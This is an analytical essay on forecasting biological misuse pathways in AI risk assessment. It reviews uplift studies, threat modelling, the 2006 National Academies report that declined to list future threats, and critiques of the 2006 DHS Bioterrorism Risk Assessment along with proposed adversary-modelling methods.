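# Forecasting specific misuse pathways in biology for AI risk assessment

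## What would it mean to forecast a misuse pathway?

AI risk assessment in biology judges whether an AI model could help someone cause mass harm with a pathogen or a toxin. The companies that build the most capable models do this before releasing a new one, and government institutes and outside researchers do it too. Most of the concern is about general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, which can explain laboratory methods and help users work out why an experiment failed. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad review of research on such models, they now match or beat experts on many tests of knowledge relevant to biological weapons, but their effect on the actual risk remains very uncertain.

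A misuse pathway is a particular route from a hostile actor's intent to public harm. Analysts usually describe it as a series of stages. Forecasting a pathway means predicting which route someone will take, or how likely someone is to try a given route and succeed. Whether anyone can make such a forecast is a separate question from whether a risk assessment needs one.

### From threat model to safeguards

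An assessment normally starts with a threat model, an explicit account of who might cause harm, with what means and through which stages. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes threat modelling as a repeated process in which developers identify, analyse and quantify potential security threats, usually with the help of specialists. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) treats threat modelling as the branch of risk modelling that deals with adversaries who mean to cause harm. Risk modelling traces the causal steps from a source of danger to a harm, then estimates how likely and how severe the harm is. It also covers accidents, such as a pipe bursting in a power station.

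Capability evaluations test what an AI model can do, or can help a person do. The simplest are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. In red-teaming, specialists question the model freely to see whether it gives dangerous help. In an uplift study, some ordinary users work on a task with the model and others work without it, and researchers compare the results. Uplift is how much better a person performs with an AI model than with other tools, such as the internet.

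That definition leaves open which other tools to compare against. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) notes that some developers compare a new model with the resources of a fixed past year and others with whatever is publicly available now. If free tools improve every year, a new model may add little to today's tools and still leave a novice far more able than a novice was a few years ago. A fixed baseline captures that growth, which a moving one hides, but it becomes less relevant as the surrounding tools change. Organisations also use the word "uplift" differently, so two published findings of it may measure different things. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), RAND, a research institute, counts any gain in human performance from access to AI; the UK's AI Safety Institute has in mind harmful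 tasks and bad actors; Anthropic gives no methodological definition; and OpenAI has used the term for the change from one model version to the next.

The developer then compares the evidence with a capability threshold, a predetermined level of ability at which the developer must add safeguards. These may be filters on users' questions and the model's answers, or limits on who gets access. A model can cross the threshold without making an attack likely. The Frontier Model Forum warns that information alone may not get a person past practical obstacles, such as getting access to a laboratory, and advises developers to use the threshold as a trigger for further assessment or safeguards.

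Biology makes each of these steps harder because much of it is dual-use, meaning that the same knowledge, materials and tools can serve legitimate or harmful ends. *Anticipating Biological Risk* (Batalis, 2024) points out that the underlying science is the same whatever the user intends. A model that helps a vaccine researcher fix a failed experiment could also help someone who intends harm, and tests of the model's ability can't show which of them is using it. Researchers also can't simply test the harmful task, because of the law, weapons treaties and the danger of spreading harmful information. Instead, they often measure how much a model helps with a similar but harmless procedure, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls a benign proxy task. Assessors then have to infer the dangerous ability from the harmless one before they can infer anything about risk.

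### Four levels of description

Anyone writing a threat model must choose among roughly four levels of specificity, from the most general to the most particular.

The top level is public harm, such as a number of deaths or an outbreak that could become a pandemic, whatever its cause. Some laws define risk at this level. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites California's SB-53, which defines catastrophic risk by death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or by more than a billion dollars in damage. The next level down specifies the kind of actor and the capability that actor would need. The Frontier Model Forum found slightly different versions of a threshold at this level across its members' policies. The threshold is whether a model significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats,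 compared with other resources. It specifies no organism or method.

The third rung holds the stages of a route. Batalis divides the route into a planning phase and a physical phase and attaches possible safeguards to the steps in each, but cautions that people backtrack and repeat steps in practice. The bottom rung holds the named agent and the method. Agent lists belong on this rung, such as the list used by the US Federal Select Agent Program to regulate who may possess, use or transfer certain pathogens and toxins.

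The dispute is about how far down this ladder prediction and assessment should go. Part of it is arithmetic, since each rung adds a condition and adding a condition can never make an event more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a mass-harm attack in some period is 1%, and that twenty routes to it are equally likely. Each route then has a chance of 0.05%. Even if the attack happens, a forecaster who named a single route will be wrong nineteen times out of twenty, while one who gave only the overall 1% chance may have been exactly right.

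More specific forecasts tend to be more useful. A government given only a figure of 1% has reason to worry but doesn't know what to build, whereas a description of the pathway's stages would help it see where a safeguard could act. An explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, makes roughly this case. It argues that safeguards that work in one case are unlikely to work for all actors and scenarios, so policymakers should define the scenarios that concern them and assess each one individually. Batalis, writing for the same centre, finds that even at the broadest level there is no comprehensive account of which outcomes count as concerning, which makes it hard to rank threats or test safeguards against them.

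Others doubt that an assessment can rely much on the lower rungs of the ladder. In 2006, a National Academies committee declined to list future biological threats. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) summarises a June 2025 meeting of more than 50 experts. Participants held that meaningful risk reduction is possible now, despite uncertainty about specific misuse pathways, through layers of defence that do not all depend on one route. This position is closer than it looks to the call for defined scenarios and actors, because that call can stop at the middle of the ladder and layered defences need at least a rough idea of the stages. The sharpest disagreement is about the bottom rung, and whether an assessment should rest on a guess about which agent and method an attacker will pick.

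### Three things called forecasting

The word "forecasting" covers at least three different tasks in this field.

One kind of forecasting is predicting what AI will be able to do. Forecasters can base these predictions on test scores from each new model, and they soon find out when they were wrong. They also have a strong reason to make them, because the evidence quickly goes out of date. One participant at the Federation of American Scientists meeting said that research shaping policy in 2025 was published in 2024 and used models from 2022.

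But correctly forecasting a model's test scores is not enough to forecast what people will achieve with the model. Two studies from February 2026, both using models from around mid-2025, show how much the two can differ. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices problems to solve at a computer. Novices with access to AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they outscored experts on three of the four task sets that had an expert baseline. But the models often scored higher alone than the novices did working with them, so the novices were missing much of the help the models could provide.

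In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a physical laboratory with or without AI models over eight weeks. Four participants with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five who had the internet alone (6.6%), and the difference was not statistically significant. With so few successes, the data are consistent with AI users succeeding at anywhere from about a quarter of the control group's rate to more than two and a half times that rate. Participants with AI also tended to get further through the intermediate steps. The trial therefore cannot rule out a sizeable benefit, and it has no direct bearing on later models. It does show that a large gain on computer-based tasks does not necessarily lead to a large gain in laboratory work.

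A second task is predicting whether an attacker will choose to attack, by which route, and when. Trends in test scores do not help much with this, because these choices depend on motives, resources and beliefs that attackers conceal, and on defences that they can observe and work around. A forecaster could know to the month when a model will reach expert level in some skill and still not know whether anyone hostile will use it.

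The third is estimating the total probability of a mass-harm event over some period, by any route. An insurer can use records of thousands of past burglaries to estimate how many a city will have next year, without knowing which houses the burglars will enter. In principle, someone could estimate the overall chance of a biological catastrophe in a similar way, but there are almost no past catastrophes to count, so the estimate has to rest mostly on judgement. Even an analyst who assesses one pathway perfectly will put the total too low if they overlook three others.

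Success at one of these tasks does not imply success at another, and assuming that it does causes much confusion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identifies the step from demonstrated capabilities to risk estimates as the main gap in the evidence on biological and chemical risks. Touzet and colleagues define capabilities as sources of risk rather than risks themselves, and they treat test scores only as inputs to a risk model.

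### Risk as scenario, likelihood and consequence

Engineers have long distinguished hazards from risks. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) define a hazard as a source of danger, while a risk includes the likelihood that the danger turns into actual damage. In their example, the ocean is the same hazard to everyone, but crossing it in a rowing boat is much riskier than crossing it in a liner.

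They define risk through three questions. What can go wrong? How likely is it? If it happens, what are the consequences? Each answer is a triplet of a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its consequence *x*, and the risk is the whole set of triplets:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i = 1, 2, …, N

The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) uses these questions and adds a fourth about the time horizon, because a 1% chance per year is a much greater risk than a 1% chance per century.

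For a deliberate attack it is natural to split the probability in two, because someone must first try and then succeed. For a single pathway over one year this gives

Risk = P(A) × P(S|A) × C

where P(A) is the probability that someone makes an attempt, P(S|A) is the probability of success given an attempt, and C is the harm if the attempt succeeds. Anterola and colleagues use a close relative of this formula, with the expected number of attempts per year in place of P(A). They then subtract the harm expected without AI, so that what remains is AI's own contribution. For biology they found the evidence too thin to derive a numerical threshold this way.

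An invented example shows how the formula works. Let the chance of an attempt be 1% a year, the chance of success 5%, and the toll 100,000 deaths. Then

0.01 × 0.05 × 100,000 = 50 expected deaths a year.

If an AI model doubles the chance of success to 10%, the figure rises to 100. It also rises to 100 if the model instead doubles the chance that someone tries. The two cases call for different safeguards, so the figure alone doesn't show which safeguards are needed.

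The bigger trouble is with the 50 itself. In this example there is no year in which 50 people die. An attack succeeds with a probability of 1 in 2,000 each year, so in almost every year nobody dies, and in a very rare one 100,000 people do. Quite different worlds share the same average:

| Yearly chance of the event | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths per year | Chance of at least one event in ten years |
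|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | 50 | 50 | 100% |
| 1 in 20 | 1,000 | 50 | 40% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 100,000 | 50 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 2,000,000 | 100 million | 50 | 0.0005% |

A health service could absorb the harm in the first row as routine, while the last row describes one of the worst disasters in history. Kaplan and Garrick object to the phrase "probability times consequence" because it equates an unlikely disaster with a frequent mishap. They prefer to say that risk is probability *and* consequence, and to draw it as a curve that shows, for each size of harm, the chance of suffering at least that much. A single value of C can also obscure a wide range of outcomes. If 99 of 100 successful attacks killed a hundred people each and the other killed ten million, the average toll would be about 100,000, which is far from the toll of any of the attacks.

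We can't quickly correct the inputs from experience either. If the true chance of an attempt were 10% a year instead of 1%, expected deaths would be 500 instead of 50. But the chance of seeing no successful attack in twenty years would be about 90% at the higher rate and 99% at the lower rate, so seeing none would barely help us tell which rate is right. Kaplan and Garrick accept that such numbers are not measured frequencies. They use "probability" to mean a degree of belief, and hold that when data are scarce there is nothing else to use. Because those beliefs are themselves uncertain, they conclude that a single curve is not enough and that an honest statement of risk requires a family of curves.

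Critics of a study of nuclear reactor accidents objected that any list of scenarios is finite, and that the worrying ones are those nobody thought of. One response is to add a category called "other" and estimate its probability. That estimate can always use the fact that nothing in the category has happened yet, since any scenario that had happened would already be listed separately. This approach suits reactors better than attackers, who may look for whatever the analysts left out, so the probability of "other" can depend on what is on the list.

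## Why did a National Academies committee refuse to list future biological threats?

An influential argument against forecasting misuse pathways predates modern AI. It comes from the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Globalization, Biosecurity, and the Future of the Life Sciences* (2006), written by a committee of the US National Academies, which advise the federal government on science. People often call it the Lemon–Relman report, after the committee's chairs, Stanley Lemon of the University of Texas Medical Branch and David Relman of Stanford. The nineteen members included the physicist Freeman Dyson and Julian Perry Robinson, a scholar of chemical and biological weapons.

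The committee had to look five to ten years ahead. Its task was to examine where the life sciences were going, judge the potential for hostile use (including the effect of several technologies working together), and recommend what scientists, health services and security agencies would need to anticipate and prevent it.

Although its charge might suggest a ranked list, the committee declined to write one. It acknowledged that readers might hope for lists of future threats, perpetrators and timelines, but wrote that it had realised "the futility of this approach". A list drawn up in 2006 would probably have a useful life "measured in months, not years". The committee added that technology was changing too fast for any committee to produce a formal risk assessment of the future threat. The wording is milder in the opening chapter of the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council report,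 where a formal assessment only "could be" futile.

### The argument

The committee didn't number its premises, but the text supplies three: new technologies appear unexpectedly, they spread around the world, and they combine.

The committee's main example of an unexpected advance was RNA interference, a way of switching off chosen genes. The technique met doubt and criticism a year before the journal *Science* named it the breakthrough of 2002. Few people had anticipated the polymerase chain reaction either, a method of copying DNA that biologists now use routinely. New discoveries arose while the committee was deliberating, and it admitted that a report written a year or two later would differ in many details.

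The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council report uses company counts to show how biotechnology spread worldwide. Brazil had 76 biotechnology firms in 1993 and 354 in 2001, and Israel went from about 30 to about 160 during the 1990s. The committee thought it hard to predict the next breakthrough and practically impossible to know where it would happen. Each new centre of expertise adds people who could misuse what they know, many of them not subject to American rules.

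Forecasting is harder still because technologies can be combined, and the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of technologies. An analyst who tracks 20 technologies has 190 possible pairs and 1,140 possible groups of three to consider. A twenty-first technology adds 20 pairs and 190 groups of three. Nearly all of these combinations will be harmless or useless, but the analyst can't know which ones without checking.

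The committee concluded from these premises that no authority could write a comprehensive list that stayed relevant. It also thought a list could do harm by giving people a false sense of security about anything left off it.

This argument has a gap, because all three premises are about technology, while the lists the committee refused to write would also have covered perpetrators and timelines. Attackers don't need the newest tools. The committee accepted that agents already on the government's list might be the most accessible ones for attackers without much skill, and that most of them would remain dangerous as new threats emerged. The premises therefore show that a list would soon be incomplete, but not that its entries would soon be wrong, and an incomplete list may still cover most of the near-term danger.

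### How the premises have held up

The premise about surprise has held up well. The committee looked ten years ahead, to 2016. In 2012, researchers turned a bacterial defence system called CRISPR into a cheap and precise tool for editing genes, which no list written in 2006 could have included, and large AI models followed.

A later National Academies panel did write a list, so it gives a fairer test of how long one can last. In 2018 it catalogued the barriers to various kinds of misuse, along with developments that might lower them. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2024), in *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models*, point out that this catalogue predates recent advances in AI and misses some ways models could lower the barriers. Yet they use the same barriers to organise their own survey of what AI might change. The catalogue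 was incomplete but still usable after six years, much longer than "months". This is probably partly because the panel catalogued barriers and capabilities, which change more slowly than particular methods.

The committee wrote that about the only safe prediction was continued rapid progress in many directions, but it also included several much more precise forecasts. It repeated an estimate that by 2010 a single laboratory worker would be able to sequence, or synthesise, about ten billion bases of DNA in a day. This was right for sequencing, since machines launched that year could read more than that, but far too optimistic for synthesis. The committee also expected the price of made-to-order DNA to fall from about $2 per base pair in 2005 to one cent within a couple of years, but it was still above one cent more than a decade later.

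An earlier National Academies volume was more confident about forecasting technology five to ten years ahead, because "the past is prologue to the future". It correctly expected computers, communications and electronics to drive the information revolution through the first decade of the century. Extrapolating an established trend can therefore work, but the two DNA forecasts show that it can also fail badly for one of two closely related technologies, and it doesn't help with a technology that doesn't exist yet.

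The evidence on worldwide spread is more mixed. The committee forecast that the United States, followed by the European Union and Japan, would stay ahead for five to ten years while Brazil, China, India and Russia gained strength. The general direction was right, but China has since moved far ahead of the other three. Even current research was hard to assess. The committee cited South Korea's growing prominence in stem cell research while noting that some of the results were in dispute, and in January 2006 investigators in Seoul found that the most famous of them were fabricated.

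A bigger difficulty is that companies and publications can spread much faster than practical skill. The committee imagined that biotechnology might enter people's homes as computers had, and noted that shops were already selling genetically modified fish as pets. Twenty years later, laboratory work is still difficult for people without training, as novices in the trial by Hong and colleagues found, with or without AI. The premise therefore holds for trained professionals in many countries but much less for the general public, and a threat model needs to consider the two groups separately.

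AI may be narrowing that difference for work done at a computer. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* (2026), from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. These agents can increasingly run some protein-design work by themselves, so less experienced people can use tools that once required a specialist.

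This is also the best evidence for the premise about combination. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) describes general-purpose AI systems that help a user choose a specialised biological tool, operate it and interpret the output. In recent evaluations, agents already showed an initial ability to choose and operate several tools. Wang, Huot and colleagues (2025) see new dual-use risks in combining AI protein models with automated laboratory work, a combination that also speeds up vaccine research.

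The committee's main example of a field merging with biology was nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules. It repeated an official estimate that the nanotechnology economy would be worth $1 trillion by 2012. But it also counted information technology among the merging fields, and warned in 2006 that the growing mass of biological data would let non-specialists design things that had once taken years of education. That is close to today's worry about uplift, although the committee expected databases to be the cause and had no reason to think of chatbots.

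### What the committee offered instead

Instead of listing threats, the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council report sorts technologies into four groups by purpose. One group covers ways of obtaining new biological variety, from which researchers select what is useful. Another covers directed design, in which researchers start with a particular product in mind. A third covers tools for understanding and manipulating living systems, and the fourth covers tools for producing, packaging and delivering biological materials. All four serve medicine, farming and industry, and the committee described the benefits of each technology alongside its dangers.

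The committee hoped that its scheme for grouping technologies would draw attention to the features they share and how they reinforce one another. It also said the scheme would help with predictions about emerging technologies, which suggests that it did not consider prediction futile. It acknowledged that the scheme rested on a small and possibly biased sample and that some technologies fitted more than one group.

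The committee's groups have held up better than a list of threats would have. CRISPR fits under tools for manipulating living systems, and AI protein design fits under directed design, so neither requires a change to the classification. But the groups have lasted partly because they are so broad. A classification that can include almost any new technology gives little warning of a particular one, and governments can't use it to decide which group to worry about first.

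The committee's second proposal was that analysts ask which properties make a pathogen or toxin dangerous, and how new technology could change that. US biodefence programmes had chosen their priorities partly because some countries had developed those agents as weapons in the twentieth century, so the list partly reflected what past weapons programmes had chosen. Focusing on properties can catch an unlisted organism that shares a dangerous property with a listed one. It is also harder to apply, since an inspector can check a freezer against a list of names much more easily than against a list of properties.

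"Lists are inherently problematic", the committee wrote, but a few pages later it conceded that setting priorities requires one. It suggested that different jobs, such as public health surveillance, research funding and intelligence work, might each need their own list. It mainly objected to letting an agreed list weaken the search for new threats.

Its third proposal was a "web of protection", which it explained by comparison with fire safety. Towns don't station a fire engine on every block. They rely on building codes, smoke detectors, sprinklers, hydrants and insurance, none of which is sufficient alone and none of which requires anyone to predict where the next fire will start. The committee's five recommendations were meant to work together in the same way:

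- keep scientific information flowing as freely as possible
- take a broader view of the range of threats
- bring more scientific expertise into the security agencies
- build a shared sense of responsibility among the world's life scientists
- strengthen public health and the ability to respond to an outbreak

Much of this works whatever route an attacker takes. Early detection of an outbreak helps whether its cause is natural or deliberate, and so do vaccine technologies that manufacturers can quickly adapt to an unexpected threat. The committee's support for openness also follows from its doubts about prediction. If nobody can say in advance which discoveries will matter, a government that restricts the flow of findings will probably impede the scientists working on defences too. The committee accepted that rare cases might justify restriction, but reported that it had tried to define them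 "without much success".

The web's weakness is that the committee never estimated how much each measure would reduce the risk, and it admitted that all of them together guaranteed nothing. A government with a limited budget still has to choose between, say, better diagnostics and more scientists in its intelligence agencies. That choice depends on which attacks it thinks are likely and how it thinks each measure would affect them. Without a written list, the government still needs these judgments, but they may go unstated, so nobody can check them.

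### Foresight without a fixed list

The committee still supported foresight. It wrote that it would be "tragic" if society failed to consider future biological threats continually, and it asked for regular reassessment of which advances could change the danger. It also recommended that Congress create an independent scientific advisory group for the intelligence agencies, "tasked with forecasting the applications and implications of technological developments in the life sciences".

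The committee wanted this group to have its own funding and staff, a small core of experts who met regularly, and a wider network for specialist questions. Members would have access to relevant classified intelligence and would write both open and secret reports. The committee had considered giving the job to an existing panel at the Defense Intelligence Agency, which met three or four times a year, but judged it too small and too closely tied to one department. The committee would not have planned a permanent forecasting body in such detail if it thought all forecasting was useless.

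The committee still supported studying attackers. It called understanding a would-be attacker's intent a "holy grail" of intelligence work and thought it increasingly necessary. It quoted a senior analyst who said there was no choice but to try as hard as possible. The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council report also repeats, without objection, an intelligence forecast that a major biological terrorist attack would probably occur by 2020.

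A set of slides that presented the findings to a federal biosecurity board, also titled *Globalization, Biosecurity and the Future of the Life Sciences* (2006), puts the position more simply: "We can anticipate some developments, but not others." That makes frequent reassessment necessary. A list that goes out of date in months is a poor basis for a ten-year plan, but it could serve a group that revises it every few months.

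Relman later kept to this middle position in *The biological century* (2010). He breaks the risk of misuse into intent, capability, vulnerability and consequence, much like the formula in the previous section, but calls attempts to express the relationship mathematically "sometimes distracting and often misplaced". One of his reasons for caution is that the parts affect one another. News of a serious vulnerability might give someone the idea of exploiting it, while a fast new way of making vaccines might deter them, so an analyst can't safely estimate each part separately and multiply the results. He still argued that all the parts were growing and that the risk was therefore rising, which is a forecast without a number.

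In the published version of *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (2025), Pannu and colleagues argue for testing what AI models can do instead of what they know about particular pathogens. In support, they cite the Lemon–Relman report, which they summarize as concluding that it is futile to predict exactly how terrorists or hostile states will try to misuse biology.

This one-sentence summary is fair if "exactly" is given full weight, since the committee did call it futile to list threats, perpetrators and timelines, which would be roughly that kind of prediction. But the summary changes the emphasis. The committee's reasons concerned the speed of technology, and it said little about whether attackers' choices are inherently unpredictable. It also estimated how soon a list would go out of date, which leaves room for short-range forecasts that are regularly revised. The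 summary also leaves out the advisory group. An AI developer can cite the 2006 report against building its tests around a fixed list of agents, but not against forecasting what its next model will be able to do, since the committee wanted a permanent body to do similar work.

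## Can probabilities be given to an intelligent attacker's choices?

In 2006, the Lemon–Relman committee left open whether anyone can forecast what an attacker will choose. That same year, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed its classified Bioterrorism Risk Assessment, which ranked 28 biological agents by risk. The assessment relied on probabilities the department had collected for attackers' decisions, including which agent they would use.

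A 2004 presidential directive called for an assessment of biological threats every two years to guide spending on biodefence. Battelle Memorial Institute, a research contractor, carried out the first one for the Department of Homeland Security, which asked the National Research Council to review the method. In *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment: A Call for Change* (2008), a committee of the council advised the government not to base decisions on the assessment until the department had corrected it. The committee's main criticism was that the department had modelled attackers as if they were a force of nature, rather than as adaptive adversaries who observe defences and change their plans in response.

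### How the 2006 assessment worked

The department took its method from nuclear safety, where engineers estimate the chance of an accident by multiplying the chances of the failures that lead up to it. Their main tool is the event tree, a diagram that splits an event into successive stages and gives each branch a probability. Each complete path through the tree is a scenario, and its probability is the product of the probabilities along it.

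According to the National Research Council's *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment of 2006*, a chapter of the review, the tree had 17 stages. Twelve represented attackers' choices, and five were points where the authorities might detect or stop an attack. The probabilities came from expert elicitation, a structured method for getting estimates from specialists. Because a probability could depend on what happened at earlier stages, the tree for each biological agent required thousands of them.

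The specialists gave a central figure and a range for each probability. A computer drew one value from each range, worked through the tree, and repeated this 500 times for every agent. It combined the probability of each scenario with an estimate of deaths from separate models. Once an attacker had chosen a given agent, a typical scenario had a probability of around one in ten billion and would cause tens of thousands of deaths or more. No single scenario contributed much, so an agent's rank depended on the sum over all its scenarios. The largest tree had 192,928 scenarios.

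The main product was a chart with a vertical line for each agent, marking its average risk and the 5th and 95th percentiles. Before drawing it, the department divided every figure by the total risk from all 28 agents, so the averages added up to one.

### The committee's objections

The committee wrote that the probability of an attacker's choice "should be an output of analysis, not an input". In its supporting thought experiment, scientists find that one of the agents is much more harmful, or much less, than they had believed. The department would update its estimate of deaths, but the tree would still have attackers choosing that agent as often as before. Likewise, if the government stockpiled a treatment for one agent, attackers who knew about it would have a reason to choose another, but attackers in the model would still choose each agent as often as before.

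An expert could in principle account for all this when giving a probability. To do it well, the expert would have to compare every option open to the attacker, work out what each would achieve, and judge how the attacker sees them, which is most of the analysis the tool was supposed to perform. The committee saw no evidence that the department's experts had done this.

Some committee members also made a weaker argument. In *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, Parnell, Borio and colleagues (2008) imagined using the same method before the attacks of 11 September 2001. Experts would have given small probabilities to that target and that weapon, and multiplying them would have made the risk look insignificant. But any attack looks improbable when described in enough detail, and the department added its scenarios together instead of judging each one alone. Multiplying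 small probabilities does no harm if the scenarios cover the likely routes and the probabilities are sound. The committee's main objection is about whether the probabilities were sound.

The committee also found the models finer than the data. The department's models of how disease spreads needed figures that did not exist for any pathogen on the list. And the ranges around each probability added work without changing the answer. If an expert thinks that the chance of success at some stage is either 10% or 30%, and finds both equally plausible, the overall chance is

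0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 30% = 20%,

which is what the tree would have given if the expert had just said 20%. The committee showed that this holds for the whole distribution of deaths as well as for the average.

In a technical review of the committee's draft, DHS (2008) answered that the ranges showed leaders how uncertain the ranking was. Without them, leaders might have taken a list numbered 1 to 28 at face value. Kaplan and Garrick, who wanted a family of risk curves instead of one, would have agreed with the department. The committee's shortcut is safe for calculating the expected toll, but it discards information about how far the ranking might move if the experts are wrong.

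The shortcut can also give the wrong figure when one unknown affects several stages. Suppose an attacker must pass two stages, and the chance of passing each is 10% for an unskilled group and 50% for a skilled one. If the two kinds of group are equally likely, the average chance at each stage is 30%, and multiplying the averages gives 9%. The correct figure is 13%, the average of 1% for an unskilled group and 25% for a skilled one. It is higher because a group that passes the first stage is probably skilled. An expert estimating the second stage should therefore give the chance for a group that has already passed the first, which is about 43%, but it is easy to forget this condition.

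Dividing by the total caused a more basic problem, because it hid changes in the total itself. The committee imagined cheap detectors and quick quarantine that together cut the expected toll from every agent by two-thirds. If three agents had expected tolls of 600, 300 and 100, the new tolls would be 200, 100 and 33, but their shares of the total would still be 60%, 30% and 10%, so the department's chart would look the same even though the country was much safer. The department replied that officials at the White House had wanted relative risk, and that removing the division was the "push of a button". That is a fair defence of the method, but officials who saw only shares could not compare biological attacks with any other danger. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation made a similar criticism of the department's process, and added that it took little account of what anyone knew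 about attackers' intentions.

The department's formula for the expected number of attacks in a series was wrong. If, after a first successful attack, each further attack succeeds with probability λ until the authorities stop the series, the expected number of successful attacks, including the first, is 1/(1 − λ). For λ = 0.9 this is 10, but the department's formula gave 1.25. The department called this a typographical error and said it had no effect because the results were relative. If that is right, an error in the overall scale of the risk could affect the whole assessment without changing the ranking. The committee thought even a correct formula would be of little use here, since a first attack would change almost every probability in the tree.

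The department disputed much else. It said that the committee had reviewed the wrong disease model, one proposed for the 2008 update, and that the 2006 assessment had used that type of model for only six agents. It also pointed out that the committee's interim report had called the method adequate but incomplete. It had also run a simpler analysis in parallel, which confirmed 75% to 80% of the priorities. This agreement suggests that the ranking did not depend much on the huge tree, which may not have been needed, but it does not show that either analysis matched attackers' real preferences. Parnell, Borio and colleagues wrote that nothing in the 2008 update would have changed the committee's findings. Most of the assessment remained secret, so outsiders could not check either side's technical claims.

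### Letting the attacker choose

The National Research Council's *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* describes several replacements that the committee proposed. The cheapest is red-teaming, in which people play the part of attackers and try to win. It can expose weaknesses that planners have missed, but it does not determine how a government should divide its budget among defences.

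A second proposal keeps most of the event tree but turns the attacker's stages into decisions. At each decision, the modelled attacker takes the branch with the greatest expected damage. Everything the attacker cannot control, including what the defenders do, still has a probability.

The most ambitious proposal covers three moves. The defender invests, the attacker observes the investment and picks an attack, and the defender then responds with whatever is in place. The government wants the investment that solves

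min over *d*, max over *a*, min over *m* of [ D(*d*, *a*) − M(*d*, *a*, *m*) ]

where *d* is the defence, *a* the attack and *m* the response. D is the expected damage before the response, and M is the damage that the response prevents. An analyst solves this from the inside out. For each pair of defence and attack, the analyst finds the best response. The attacker then takes the attack that does the most damage despite that response, and the government picks the defence whose worst attack is least bad. Nobody has to supply the probability that the attacker will choose a given route, because the choice follows from the calculation.

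Brown, Carlyle and Wood of the Naval Postgraduate School developed this model in an appendix to the National Academies' review. They called the department's tool descriptive and their own prescriptive, since they wanted to recommend prudent investments. The committee said that following its advice did not require predicting what terrorists would do and would produce a conservative estimate of risk.

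The committee's last proposal was a game-theoretic model, in which attacker and defender each choose with the other's options in mind. The model treats the harm from each combination of choices as uncertain, and solving it gives the probabilities of the attacker's actions. The committee admitted that the model could not yet compare whole packages of defences, and that nobody knew how long it would take to run on a problem of realistic size. The committee also accepted that perhaps none of its proposed alternatives would be adequate alone.

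### What happens when attackers can switch

An invented example shows how much the choice of method can matter. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that someone attempts an attack, and there are two routes, A and B, which would cause equal harm. Attackers choose A 70% of the time, and it succeeds 20% of the time. They choose B the other 30% of the time, and it succeeds 15% of the time. The yearly chance of a successful attack is

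0.10 × (0.70 × 0.20 + 0.30 × 0.15) = 1.85%.

The government now builds a defence that cuts A's chance of success from 20% to 2%. The benefit depends on how attackers respond.

| Response of those who would have chosen A | Yearly chance of a successful attack | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|
| They choose A anyway | 0.59% | 68% |
| Half of them switch to B | 1.05% | 44% |
| All of them switch to B | 1.50% | 19% |
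| All of them give up | 0.45% | 76% |

An analyst who kept the original probabilities would report the first row, and would underestimate the remaining risk by a factor of about two and a half if every attacker switched. The mistake can also lead an official to buy the wrong defence. Suppose the same money could instead buy a broader defence that cuts the chance of success on both routes to 10%. The yearly risk would then be 1%, whichever route attackers chose. The narrow defence is much better than this if attackers' choices are fixed, but clearly worse if they all switch. The two are equally good when about 45% of the attackers who would have used A move to B. The official therefore only needs to judge whether the true share is above or below 45%.

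Parnell, who had chaired the 2008 committee, made this point more generally with Smith and Moxley in *Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis* (2009). They compared the standard method with a defender–attacker–defender model. According to Newswise's *Risk Analysts Propose New Ways to Assess Terrorist Risk* (2009), they concluded that treating attackers' decisions as chance events can give a different ranking of risks and may underestimate the total. In *A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods for Counterterrorism Risk* (2011), Merrick and Parnell applied a range of methods to one problem, screening shipping containers for radioactive material. They found that directly judging the probabilities of attackers' decisions is complex, particularly when attackers adapt. Models of the attacker's own decision break that judgement into smaller parts and show how risk shifts once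 a defence is in place.

The invented example also gives a reason to doubt these models. An attacker who always took the best option would never have chosen B, because A succeeded more often. If 30% of attackers did choose B, some of them must have had other aims, lacked the means for A, or misjudged their chances. Such people might not all notice the new defence and switch.

### The case for keeping the probabilities

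The department had made a related objection in its 2008 reply. It argued that the committee's models assume an attacker who knows which early choices will eventually do the most damage. The US government had spent a decade modeling consequences and still could not always predict them, so terrorists were unlikely to do better. A realistic model would need to include the consequences attackers expect, which may be quite different from the real ones, and nobody had data on those expectations. The department also said its intelligence analysts had considered attackers' aims and reasoning when they gave their probabilities.

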